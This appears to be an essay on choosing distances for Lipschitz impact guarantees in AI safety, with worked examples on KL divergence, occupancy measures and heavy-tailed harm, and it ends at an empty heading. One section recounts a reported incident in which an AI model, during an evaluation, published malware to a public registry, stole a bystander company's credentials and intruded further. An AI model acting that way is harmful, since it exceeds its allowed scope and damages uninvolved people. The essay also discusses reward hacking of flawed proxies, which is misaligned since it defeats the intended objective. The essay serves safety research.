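# Choosing distances on actions and world states for Lipschitz guarantees on AI impact

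## What a Lipschitz guarantee on impact says

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an artificial agent changes the world. AI safety researchers look for such rules because an agent built to reach a goal has no reason to preserve things the goal doesn't mention. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples: a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases, and a program that should remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files. Nobody can list in advance everything such an agent should leave alone, so researchers hope that "change little" will be easier to specify.

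A Lipschitz guarantee is one way to turn that hope into a theorem. It uses a baseline, which is a course of action that everyone agrees is harmless, usually doing nothing. The guarantee is that an agent whose behaviour stays close to the baseline leaves the world close to where the baseline would have left it. More precisely, the distance between the two resulting world states is at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two courses of action. This is useful because an engineer can usually limit what an agent does more easily than what follows from it. But neither distance has an obvious unit, so someone has to choose how to measure each, and most of the guarantee's value depends on those choices.

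### A room with eight states

In an invented example, an agent works in a room where a vase is intact or broken, a box is on the left or the right, and a record is private or disclosed. These three features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. At the start, the vase is intact, the box is on the left and the record is private.

The agent can do nothing, move the box, break the vase or disclose the record. It can move the box back, but it can't undo breaking the vase or disclosing the record. Moving the box or breaking the vase takes 1 unit of effort. Disclosing the record takes 0.1, because the agent only has to send a file. Nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it. The numbers and the calculations that use them are made up for illustration and aren't based on published work.

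The room is a simple Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the room, every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the rewards depend on the task the owner sets. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, and "doing nothing" here means taking that action.

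### Distances and the Lipschitz constant

A metric is a distance that meets three conditions. It is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. The number of features in which two states of the room differ is a metric. The starting state is at distance 1 from the state in which only the vase is broken, and at distance 3 from the state in which everything has changed.

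Two weaker kinds of distance also matter. A pseudometric may be zero between different points. If the designer counts only the vase and the box, two rooms that differ only in whether a record is private or disclosed are at distance 0, and no calculation that uses this distance can distinguish them. A quasi-metric may differ by direction. For example, a designer might assign 5 to breaking a vase and 1 to mending it, which is reasonable because people mostly mind damage more than repair. A distance that may have both properties is a quasi-pseudometric.

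Actions often have uncertain results, so the designer needs a distance between probability distributions over states. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an action leaves the room unchanged nine times in ten and otherwise changes all three features. Its total variation distance from doing nothing is 0.1, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because Wasserstein distance depends on how far away the bad outcome is as well as how likely it is.

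The Lipschitz constant ties an input distance to an output distance. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a function f between two metric spaces as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs (strictly the supremum, since there may be no largest):

$$K_{d_1,d_2}(f) = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{d_2(f(x), f(y))}{d_1(x, y)}.$$

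The Lipschitz constant of an agent's effect on the world depends on the distances used for actions and for world states, so it is undefined until both have been chosen.

Now the guarantee itself. Write $a$ for what the agent does, $a_0$ for the baseline, $F(a)$ for the state (or distribution over states) that results, $d_A$ for the action distance and $d_S$ for the outcome distance. Then

$$d_S\big(F(a), F(a_0)\big) \le L \cdot d_A(a, a_0).$$

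This inequality is slightly weaker than the full definition because it compares each action only with the baseline. Any L that works for all pairs of actions also works here, but a smaller L may be enough. If some action is at distance 0 from the baseline but has a different outcome, no finite L satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side is 0 for every L.

### From action to outcome, and from outcome to harm

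Reinforcement learning theorists routinely make similar assumptions. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, put one metric on states and another on actions, and assume that the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions is at most a constant times the combined distance between the states and actions that led to them. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) assumes that the distribution of states is Lipschitz in the policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions), with total variation as the distance between policies. Neither paper is about impact, and both assume the inequality rather than prove it.

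The premise can be strong. Long and colleagues require their constant to be below 1, so that differences shrink at every step, because otherwise the constants in their results can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The eight-state room does not meet this requirement. If two copies of the room differ only in the vase and the agent does nothing in each, they still differ by one feature afterwards, so the ratio is 1 at that step and every later one. Assuming that differences shrink rules out permanent damage, which is a large part of why anyone would want an impact guarantee.

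Work on self-driving cars offers something closer to the guarantee on impact. Pedestrians react to cars, so data on pedestrians gathered under one driving plan may not predict how they behave under the next. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) prove that the pedestrian's path changes by at most a constant, β_T, times the largest change in the car's controls. They derive β_T from the length of the drive and from Lipschitz constants that they assume for the motion of car and pedestrian. They then take the radius around the predicted path that contained the pedestrian with 90% probability under the old plan, add β_T times the change of plan, and require the new plan to keep clear of the wider zone. In their simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the share of paths inside the zone stayed at the target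 with the added term, but dropped to near zero in the early episodes without it.

So an inequality of this kind can be useful, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a separate function to measure harm. In their pedestrian example, it measures how far the car has intruded on a minimum separation, and a drive counts as safe if the intrusion is never positive. If the pedestrian turns up one metre from her predicted position, then by the triangle inequality her separation from the car is at most one metre less than predicted. The change in her path therefore bounds the change in danger, with a constant of 1, because the danger is collision and the distance is in metres.

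A safety claim thus needs two links, one from action distance to outcome distance and another from outcome distance to harm. Let $h(s)$ be the harm in state s, and suppose that harm never differs between two states by more than K times their outcome distance. Asadi and colleagues prove a composition lemma, which tells us that constants multiply along a chain of Lipschitz functions. Applied here, it gives

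$$\text{extra harm} \le K \cdot L \cdot d_A(a, a_0).$$

A Lipschitz proof about the environment gives L but not K. Finding K takes almost no extra work for a car and a pedestrian, but it is harder for impact in general, because the purpose of measuring impact was to avoid writing down $h$.

Researchers have long asked whether a usable K might exist anyway. Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, an encyclopedia entry last revised in 2015 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, treats this as an open problem. Its reason for optimism is that a much simpler quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might be an upper bound on the complicated and value-laden quantity "impact on literally everything cared about". In the terms used here, a distance chosen without reference to human values might still have a finite K.

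The room shows what is at stake. Say the owner rates a disclosed record as a harm of 50, a broken vase as 2 and a moved box as 0. If outcome distance counts changed features, K is 50. If it counts only the vase and the box, disclosure produces a harm of 50 at an outcome distance of 0, and there is no K at all, however good the proof about L. (Here the harms are given. How to test the link when nobody can write them down is a harder matter.)

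### Which baseline

The guarantee compares the agent with a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. *Inaction* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. *Stepwise inaction* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did except its last action, and had done nothing instead.

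An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause, as when Krakovna and colleagues' agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Penalizing departures from inaction instead gives the agent a reason to offset its own good work. For example, it collects a reward for lifting a vase off a belt, then puts the vase back to break because that is what would have happened without it.

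Those problems concern incentives, but the choice of baseline also affects whether an inequality can hold. Suppose the designer measures action distance from doing nothing and outcome distance from the starting state, in a world that changes by itself. Then an agent that does nothing has action distance 0 but a positive outcome distance, so no L satisfies the guarantee even for that agent. The starting state works as a baseline only if the world doesn't change by itself, as in the room, and there it is the same as the state that results from inaction.

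Stepwise inaction has a different weakness. Once the agent has broken the vase, the next comparison is with a room in which the vase is already broken, so the bound applies anew at each step. In the room example, the triangle inequality limits the agent's total departure from the starting state to L times its total effort over all steps, so the departure is bounded only if the total effort is. Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing the whole future that would follow if the agent did nothing from now on with the one that would have followed if it had also skipped its last action.

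Staying close to a baseline is only as good as the baseline itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. An agent that copies this do-nothing baseline perfectly has action distance 0 and outcome distance 0, so it meets the guarantee for every L even if it crashes.

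### Penalties are not bounds

The two best-known outcome distances in this literature are relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, and attainable utility, the average difference in the best value the agent could attain under a set of reward functions. Their inventors did not propose them for a guarantee. They proposed them as penalties inside the agent's reward. At each step, in Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent receives

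$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, d is the measure of deviation and β sets how heavily deviation weighs.

This formula has no action distance and no ceiling on deviation. By design, an agent will accept the penalty if the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that should make an omelette. A constraint against irreversible change would stop it from breaking the eggs however large the reward. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs for a large reward but still avoid breaking a vase for a small one. A guarantee with a fixed L brings back some of the inflexibility they were trying to avoid.

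Their evidence does not by itself support a Lipschitz guarantee either. They trained agents in small grid worlds and, for each penalty in each world, tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences. Those experiments give evidence about which behaviour a well-tuned penalty can produce, but they don't measure how much the world changes per unit of action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem of low impact into a baseline, a measure of impact and a model of the world for predicting effects. Turning relative reachability or attainable utility into a Lipschitz guarantee also requires choosing an action distance and showing that a useful L exists.

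### One cheap action

The room is small enough to work this out in full. Let the outcome distance be the number of changed features, and the action distance from doing nothing be the effort spent.

| Plan | Effort | Features changed | Features per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclose the record | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Move the box and break the vase | 2 | 2 | 1 |
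| Break the vase and disclose the record | 1.1 | 2 | about 1.8 |
| Do all three | 2.1 | 3 | about 1.4 |

L must be at least as large as every number in the last column, so disclosure forces it up to 10. The guarantee is then that a plan changes at most ten features per unit of effort. This is true, but it rules out nothing the agent can do. The room has only three features, so the guarantee can only restrict plans that take less than 0.3 units of effort. The only such plan is to disclose the record, which changes one feature, exactly as many as the guarantee allows.

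Without disclosure, L would be 1, and the guarantee would rule out, for instance, any plan of effort 1 that both breaks the vase and moves the box. The vase and the box are just as hard to change as before, but the possibility of sending one file removes all protection from them. A single action whose impact is disproportionate to its effort makes the bound useless for all other actions.

This is a *trivial bound*, one that holds for every agent or permits every outcome, and so excludes nothing. Whether a bound is trivial depends on both L and the size of the world, as measured by the outcome distance. In a room with a hundred features, the same L = 10 would exclude a plan of effort 1 that altered eleven of them. But if disclosure took 0.001 units of effort instead of 0.1, L would be 1,000, and even in the larger room the bound would exclude no outcome of a plan of effort 1.

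The designer might require the agent to satisfy L = 1 instead of L = 10. Disclosure would then violate the bound, because it changes one feature when the bound allows a change of only 0.1. This is a good result if the agent's job is to tidy up, but if its job is to send the record to the owner's doctor, no agent can do the job and satisfy the bound. An *unsatisfiable bound* is one that no useful agent in the environment can meet with a finite constant, or with one small enough to be useful. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for penalties in environments that are very sensitive to the agent's actions. The agent does not act at all unless the penalty's weight is small, but a penalty with a small weight may fail to prevent side effects.

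Another option is to leave the record out of the outcome distance and count only the vase and the box. L then drops to 1 and the agent can do its job, which on paper is the best guarantee so far. But the guarantee does not restrict the agent from publishing the owner's private papers, because doing so is now at distance 0 from doing nothing. A *blind distance* is an outcome distance that is zero or small between states that differ in something important. According to the Arbital entry, any safe impact measure must capture every change that a human might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low in impact. In the room example, each easy way of meeting one of these requirements fails the other.

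The designer could instead adjust the action distance. They could keep all three features in the outcome distance and set disclosure at distance 1 from doing nothing, however little effort it takes. L would then be 1. Effort plainly does not justify that distance, so the designer would need another reason for choosing it.

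## Choosing a distance on actions and policies

In the room, putting disclosure at distance 1 from doing nothing made the guarantee work, but only someone who already knew that disclosure mattered would have chosen that number. Designers would prefer a rule that gives the distance between any two actions without requiring them to study the consequences first. Several such rules exist, and they differ in which actions they count as small.

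### Distances between single actions

The simplest choice is the discrete metric, which puts any two different actions at distance 1. Moving the box by a centimetre and setting fire to the house are then equally far from doing nothing. This metric needs no units and works for any set of actions, but L must be as large as the largest impact a single action can have, which usually makes the bound uninformative.

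For a robot, the designer can measure the force its motors apply or how far its arm travels, so that a small action is a slight movement. This is often reasonable because small pushes tend to have small effects on physical objects, and the bound on the pedestrian's path relied on it. In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) illustrate what a designer loses by ignoring displacement with an agent that imitates an expert, with every action off by the same tiny amount ε. The same-or-different rule puts the two at the maximum distance of 1, however small ε is, while displacement puts them at distance ε. Maran and colleagues prove that the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times the average displacement, provided that the long-run value of an action is Lipschitz. They call the standard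 condition for ensuring this Lipschitz property "very demanding and often unrealistic", and it usually fails when small differences grow from step to step.

The guarantee only compares each push with no push, so a threshold need not break it. If a vase tips over at a push of 5 newtons, L must be at least 1/5 of a feature per newton. But pressing a keyboard key takes about half a newton, and the effect depends on what the key controls rather than on how hard it is pressed.

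Software agents don't exert physical force, so their designers need another way to measure the size of an action. One measure is the money, energy or computing time an action uses, which is easy to meter and limit. Designers can also count the characters in a message or program, or use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. By these measures, a short message or a minor change to existing code is a small action. But changing one character in a command can change which folder it deletes.

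### A free upload

For software agents, an action's cost and length are poor guides to its consequences, because copying code takes almost no resources and other people's computers do most of the work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the company had given its model Claude Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a fictional network. The prompt stated there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model found setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a package (a bundle of code) that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

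The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. The company's scanner routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

Measured by money spent, publishing the package seems to have been at distance 0 from doing nothing. The model tried to get funds for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that didn't ask for one. Package length is no better as a measure, because the number of affected systems depended on who was installing packages that hour. Effort gives a larger distance, since the model took many steps to get an account, and Anthropic thinks that a human going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was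 no longer an exercise. But those steps reflect how hard it was to open an account, and an agent that already had one could have published the same package with a single command.

An action's impact also depends on its surroundings. If the test environment had been sealed, as everyone involved believed, the same upload would have reached nobody. A distance that depends only on the action has the same value in both cases, so L has to be large enough for the worse one. A distance that also depends on the situation could have different values, but someone has to judge the situation correctly. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

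### Distances between policies

Many agents, including language models, choose their actions at random, so it makes sense to compare their policies. The Wasserstein distance turns any distance on actions into a distance on policies. With the same-or-different rule, the result is total variation, as Metelli (2024) points out in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes*. If the designer of the room starts from effort, a policy that discloses the record with probability 0.01 and otherwise does nothing is at distance 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 from doing nothing. A policy distance based on effort therefore has the same fault as effort itself.

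Another approach is to pick a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of human operators or of an earlier model, and measure distance by how much an agent's action probabilities differ from that policy's. Publishing malware takes little effort, but a sensible trusted policy hardly ever does it, so an agent that does it often is far from that policy.

Write Q for the trusted policy's probabilities, P for the agent's and TV for the total variation distance between them. Let the harm h lie between 0 and M. Expected harm equals the probability that harm exceeds t, added up over all t from 0 to M, and at each t the two probabilities by definition differ by at most TV. So

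$$E_P[h] - E_Q[h] = \int_0^M \big(P(h>t) - Q(h>t)\big)\,dt \le M \cdot TV(P,Q).$$

This is a Lipschitz bound with constant M.

Developers of language models more often use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments, developers typically subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. KL divergence is not a metric, since KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ and the triangle inequality can fail. It still limits harm, through Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most the square root of KL/2. Therefore

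$$E_P[h] - E_Q[h] \le M \sqrt{KL(P\|Q)/2}.$$

This is not a Lipschitz bound in KL, because the slope of a square root is unbounded near zero. A better proof would not fix this. If a fair coin's probability of heads shifts by a small amount δ, total variation is δ but KL is only about 2δ², so the ratio of total variation to KL grows without limit as δ shrinks. A designer who wants a Lipschitz constant can use the square root of KL as the distance, which gives a constant of M/√2, but cutting the KL budget by a factor of 100 then cuts the permitted harm by only a factor of 10.

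Maximum divergence, also known as Rényi divergence of order infinity, is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x). Call that ratio R. No event is more than R times as likely under P as under Q, so expected harm is at most R times what it was, and

$$E_P[h] - E_Q[h] \le (R-1)\,E_Q[h].$$

If the designer takes R − 1 as the distance, this is a Lipschitz bound whose constant is the trusted policy's own expected harm.

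### From one in a million to one in a hundred

Suppose that the trusted policy in the room discloses the record with probability 0.000001 and otherwise moves the box. A second policy does the same but discloses with probability 0.01. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

This is small, the same KL divergence (about 0.082 nats) as changing a fair coin into one that lands heads 70% of the time. So a KL budget that lets an agent lean moderately towards one of two harmless options also lets it make a catastrophe ten thousand times more likely. This happens because KL multiplies the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 9.2, by the new probability of 0.01. Even if disclosure were a thousand times rarer under the trusted policy, the divergence would increase by only 0.07 nats.

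Disclosure has a harm of 50, so expected harm rises by 0.5. The bound from total variation is also 0.5. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 10.1, about twenty times too large, because it doesn't account for how rare disclosure was initially.

A cap on maximum divergence gives a very different result in this case. If R may be at most 2, the probability of disclosure can rise only to two in a million, but useful actions can't become more than twice as likely either. For the agent to be certain of taking an action that the trusted policy takes 1% of the time, R must be at least 100, and then the probability of disclosure may rise to one in ten thousand. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design from 2016, makes this tradeoff explicit. It draws at random from the best fraction q of what the trusted policy would do, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

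KL and maximum divergence don't work if the trusted policy always does nothing. Such a policy gives every other action probability 0, so both divergences are infinite for an agent that ever acts. The trusted policy must therefore already do the task at least some of the time, and the guarantee then includes whatever harm that policy causes.

### Small changes at every step

These bounds apply to a single choice. An agent that acts many times can stay near the trusted policy at every step and still reach a very different state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for patients with diabetes. Its training reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the trained policy is somewhat more likely than the trusted one to give a slightly smaller dose. The two policies look almost the same at any one moment, but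 over time the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, which give the share of time, discounted by γ, that the agent spends in each state taking each action. They also prove that penalizing divergence from the trusted policy's action probabilities is not reliable in general. For a broad class of divergences that includes total variation and KL, and however the penalty is scaled, there is an environment where some policy beats the trusted one on the penalized reward but does worse on the true reward.

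The construction in that proof also applies to the room. Suppose the trusted policy discloses the record with probability 0.01 at each step, and the new policy with probability 0.02. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step, but with γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in which the record is public rises from about a half under the trusted policy to about two thirds under the new one. If the designer halves both probabilities and also halves 1 − γ, the divergence halves but the shares barely change. The proof does not cover maximum divergence, which depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. That ratio stays at 2 here. But ratios multiply across steps, so a cap of 2 at each step permits a ratio of about 1,000 after ten steps.

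Laidlaw and colleagues then trained agents on flawed rewards in five simulated environments. They penalized the agents for distance from a trusted policy, measured either between action probabilities or between occupancy measures. For each, they tried KL divergence and chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The table gives the true reward, which the agents did not see during training. Higher is better.

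| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (equivalent) |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

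Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the trusted policy. Occupancy penalties made the most difference for insulin, where action penalties gave no improvement. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4 there. In traffic control, the advantage of occupancy penalties was small, and one version, χ² on states alone, reached only −2.18. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight, which a designer can't pick this way without knowing the true reward.

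For chatbots the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because a response to a prompt amounts to a single choice. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to stop being equivalent once language models held long conversations or used tools. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied tool-using models that operate websites and phone apps, and found that a moderate KL penalty on actions made scores on single steps a better predictor of success on whole tasks. The paper's theoretical bound is much weaker than that result might suggest. If KL is at most ε in every state, the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state to how often that state appears in the training data rises by at most H√(2ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps and ρ is the probability of the rarest state in the data. With ε = 0.005, H = 20 and ρ = 0.001, the bound allows that ratio to rise by 2,000.

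Occupancy comes with a proper guarantee, though it rests on an assumption about the reward. Suppose that the flawed reward has a correlation of r with the true reward under the trusted policy, and that the agent never does anything the trusted policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where each gain is relative to the trusted policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has really improved. They also show that in some environments it is never positive, even though a better policy exists.

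This guarantee takes more work to use than a penalty on actions, because the designer has to run the policy to find out which states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, then estimate the divergence from its output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does the same, except when states and actions are discrete, where it counts visits in sampled runs.

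A later test of occupancy penalties was less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe policy, a policy that exploits a flawed reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. The penalty must be heavy enough to rank the exploiting policy below the good one, but light enough to keep the good one above the safe one. With a penalty based on χ² and policies that spread their choices among high-valued actions, a weight that did both existed in all ten runs in one world and in none in the other three. With policies that usually take the best-looking action and occasionally a random one, such a weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four worlds. So even occupancy penalties often fail to separate good departures from bad ones. One of the four worlds involves watering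 tomatoes, a task on which Laidlaw and colleagues had clear success, so the result probably depends on the trusted policy as well as on the divergence.

### Harm without a ceiling

The bounds for total variation and KL both use M, the largest possible harm. If harm has no upper limit, total variation gives no bound, because a tiny probability of a large enough disaster can raise expected harm by any amount. Whether KL gives a bound depends on how fast the probability of harm under the trusted policy decreases as the harm gets larger.

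*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the trusted policy's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the trusted policy, some policy within the limit has a mean reward above the target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

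The proof is short. Pick a large t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. The average reward goes up by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t now sits at t or beyond. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{Q(X > t)},$$

where X is the reward. For a heavy tail, the logarithm is eventually smaller than at, so the cost is smaller than ca. Since a can be as small as anyone likes, the cost goes to zero while the gain stays at c. To carry the result over to policies, Kwa and colleagues assume that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the total reward depends only on the final state. Both are true of a language model that writes a text and receives a score at the end.

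Kwa and colleagues are concerned with flawed rewards. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same mathematics applies to an impact guarantee, with harm in place of reward. If harm is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, no positive KL budget gives any bound on expected harm, Lipschitz or otherwise. Kwa and colleagues note that KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness.

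With light tails, by contrast, a finite KL budget keeps the mean finite, and the change in the mean goes to zero as KL does. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice.

It isn't clear how often heavy tails occur in trained systems. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for texts with unusually high scores, producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and barely raised the average score. They prove that the bad policies exist but don't claim that training would usually find them. The problem can't occur if the reward is bounded.

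But bounding a reward does not bound the harm in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if the designer clips the reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing past that range. An impact guarantee that sets M at a convenient figure would fail to account for large disasters in the same way.

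Divergences that punish large ratios more severely can cope with heavier tails. The main step in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and applied to harm it gives

$$E_P[h] - E_Q[h] \le \sigma \sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of harm under the trusted policy. This needs σ to be finite but doesn't need a largest harm. Maximum divergence needs only a finite average. The next table applies all four bounds to the example in which disclosure goes from one in a million to one in a hundred.

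| Distance from the trusted policy | Value | Quantity the bound relies on | Bound on extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | Largest harm: 50 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence | 0.082 | Largest harm: 50 | 10.1 |
| Square root of χ² | 10 | Standard deviation of harm: 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Largest ratio minus 1 | 9,999 | Average harm: 0.00005 | 0.5 |

This change looks small in total variation and KL but enormous in the other two. But the last two bounds require knowing how much harm the trusted policy does, including in events too rare to have shown up in testing. If disclosure happens once in a million runs and the designer has observed ten thousand, the estimate of average harm will probably be zero.

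### How to choose

For a machine that works by moving things, differences in force or displacement are a sensible measure of the distance between actions, as long as the machine can't reach switches, keyboards or a network. If its policy is random, the Wasserstein distance built on displacement is better than total variation, which would treat even a tiny difference in displacement as complete disagreement.

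If a trusted policy does the task tolerably well, a divergence from it is usually better than any measure of size. Total variation is enough when harm has a known ceiling and a rise of one percentage point in the probability of the worst outcome would be acceptable. Maximum divergence is safer when the concern is rare catastrophes, and the designer should apply it to whole plans rather than single steps. KL is convenient because training often computes it, but a guarantee based on it should include the square root and state the assumption about tails.

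Choosing a distance is hard for software agents that do new things, because no easily computed distance tracks the consequences of their actions. One option is to remove the actions that break the bound, such as disclosure in the room example. A sealed environment does this for a real agent, but the guarantee then depends on the seal holding. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented its incidents includes checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time.

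Removing actions doesn't help if the agent's job is to send things. The designer can instead set a minimum distance by hand for every action whose effects leave the agent's workspace, such as publishing, paying or sending a message. The distance is then the larger of this minimum and the cost. In the room, a minimum of 1 for sending anything lowers L to 1, and this time a general rule about sending justifies the number. A list of ways out of a workspace is much shorter than a list of possible harms, but if it misses a route, L goes back up to whatever that route allows.

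The remaining option is to compute the action distance from predicted consequences, which occupancy measures partly do. But the closer the action distance comes to the outcome distance, the less informative the inequality between them becomes. If the designer defines the distance between two actions as the distance between their predicted outcomes, then L is trivially 1 for every agent whenever the predictions are right. In that case, it would be simpler to limit the predicted outcome distance directly and focus on checking the predictions.

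## Measuring world change by physical quantities or chosen features

A limit on outcomes needs a distance between world states, and the most literal one measures how far matter has moved. For every atom, find how far it is from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing, then add these distances up. If each atom counts in proportion to its mass, this gives

$$d_{\text{atom}}(s, s') = \sum_j m_j \,\|x_j(s) - x_j(s')\|,$$

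where $m_j$ is the mass of atom j and $x_j$ is its position. The unit is the kilogram-metre, and when the outcome is uncertain the designer takes the expected value. The appeal is that nobody has to decide what matters.

To apply this measure to the room, suppose the box weighs 10 kg and its two places are 2 metres apart, the vase weighs 1 kg and falls 1 metre, and the record is a 16-character password that ends up in the flash memory of a stranger's computer. Flash memory stores data by moving electrons, so storing the password need not move any atoms. If the designer also counts electrons, and storing each of the 128 bits moves a thousand electrons ten nanometres, the total is about 10⁻³³ kilogram-metres. The table also includes a harmless action outside the room for comparison.

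| Action | Matter moved (kg·m) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stir a million-tonne lake by one metre | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Move the box | 20 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 2 |
| Disclose the password | about 10⁻³³ | 50 |

The ranking is the reverse of what the owner wants. Sending the password also warms the computers slightly and stirs some air, but so does sending a birthday greeting of the same length. Stirring a lake could be seen as only swapping identical water molecules. A Wasserstein distance accounts for this by matching identical atoms so that they move as little as possible, which cuts the lake's figure to roughly 0.1, still far above the password's.

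With electrons included, the room has the finite K sought on Arbital, but that K is more than 10³⁴ units of harm per kilogram-metre. A cap strict enough to prevent the disclosure would also stop the agent from disturbing a grain of dust. Arbital rejects the atom distance because chaotic processes such as the weather would make it large for every strategy. Counting the particles that an action influences has the same problem, because every action influences everything. Even a one-gram weight on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon.

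Naiff and Goel take a larger example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance. Over a billion years this changes the orbits of the planets, which displaces so much mass that killing every human is a trivial impact by comparison. The essay *Worrying about the Vase* adds that a symmetric particle distance penalizes mending a vase as much as breaking it.

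### Whose physics?

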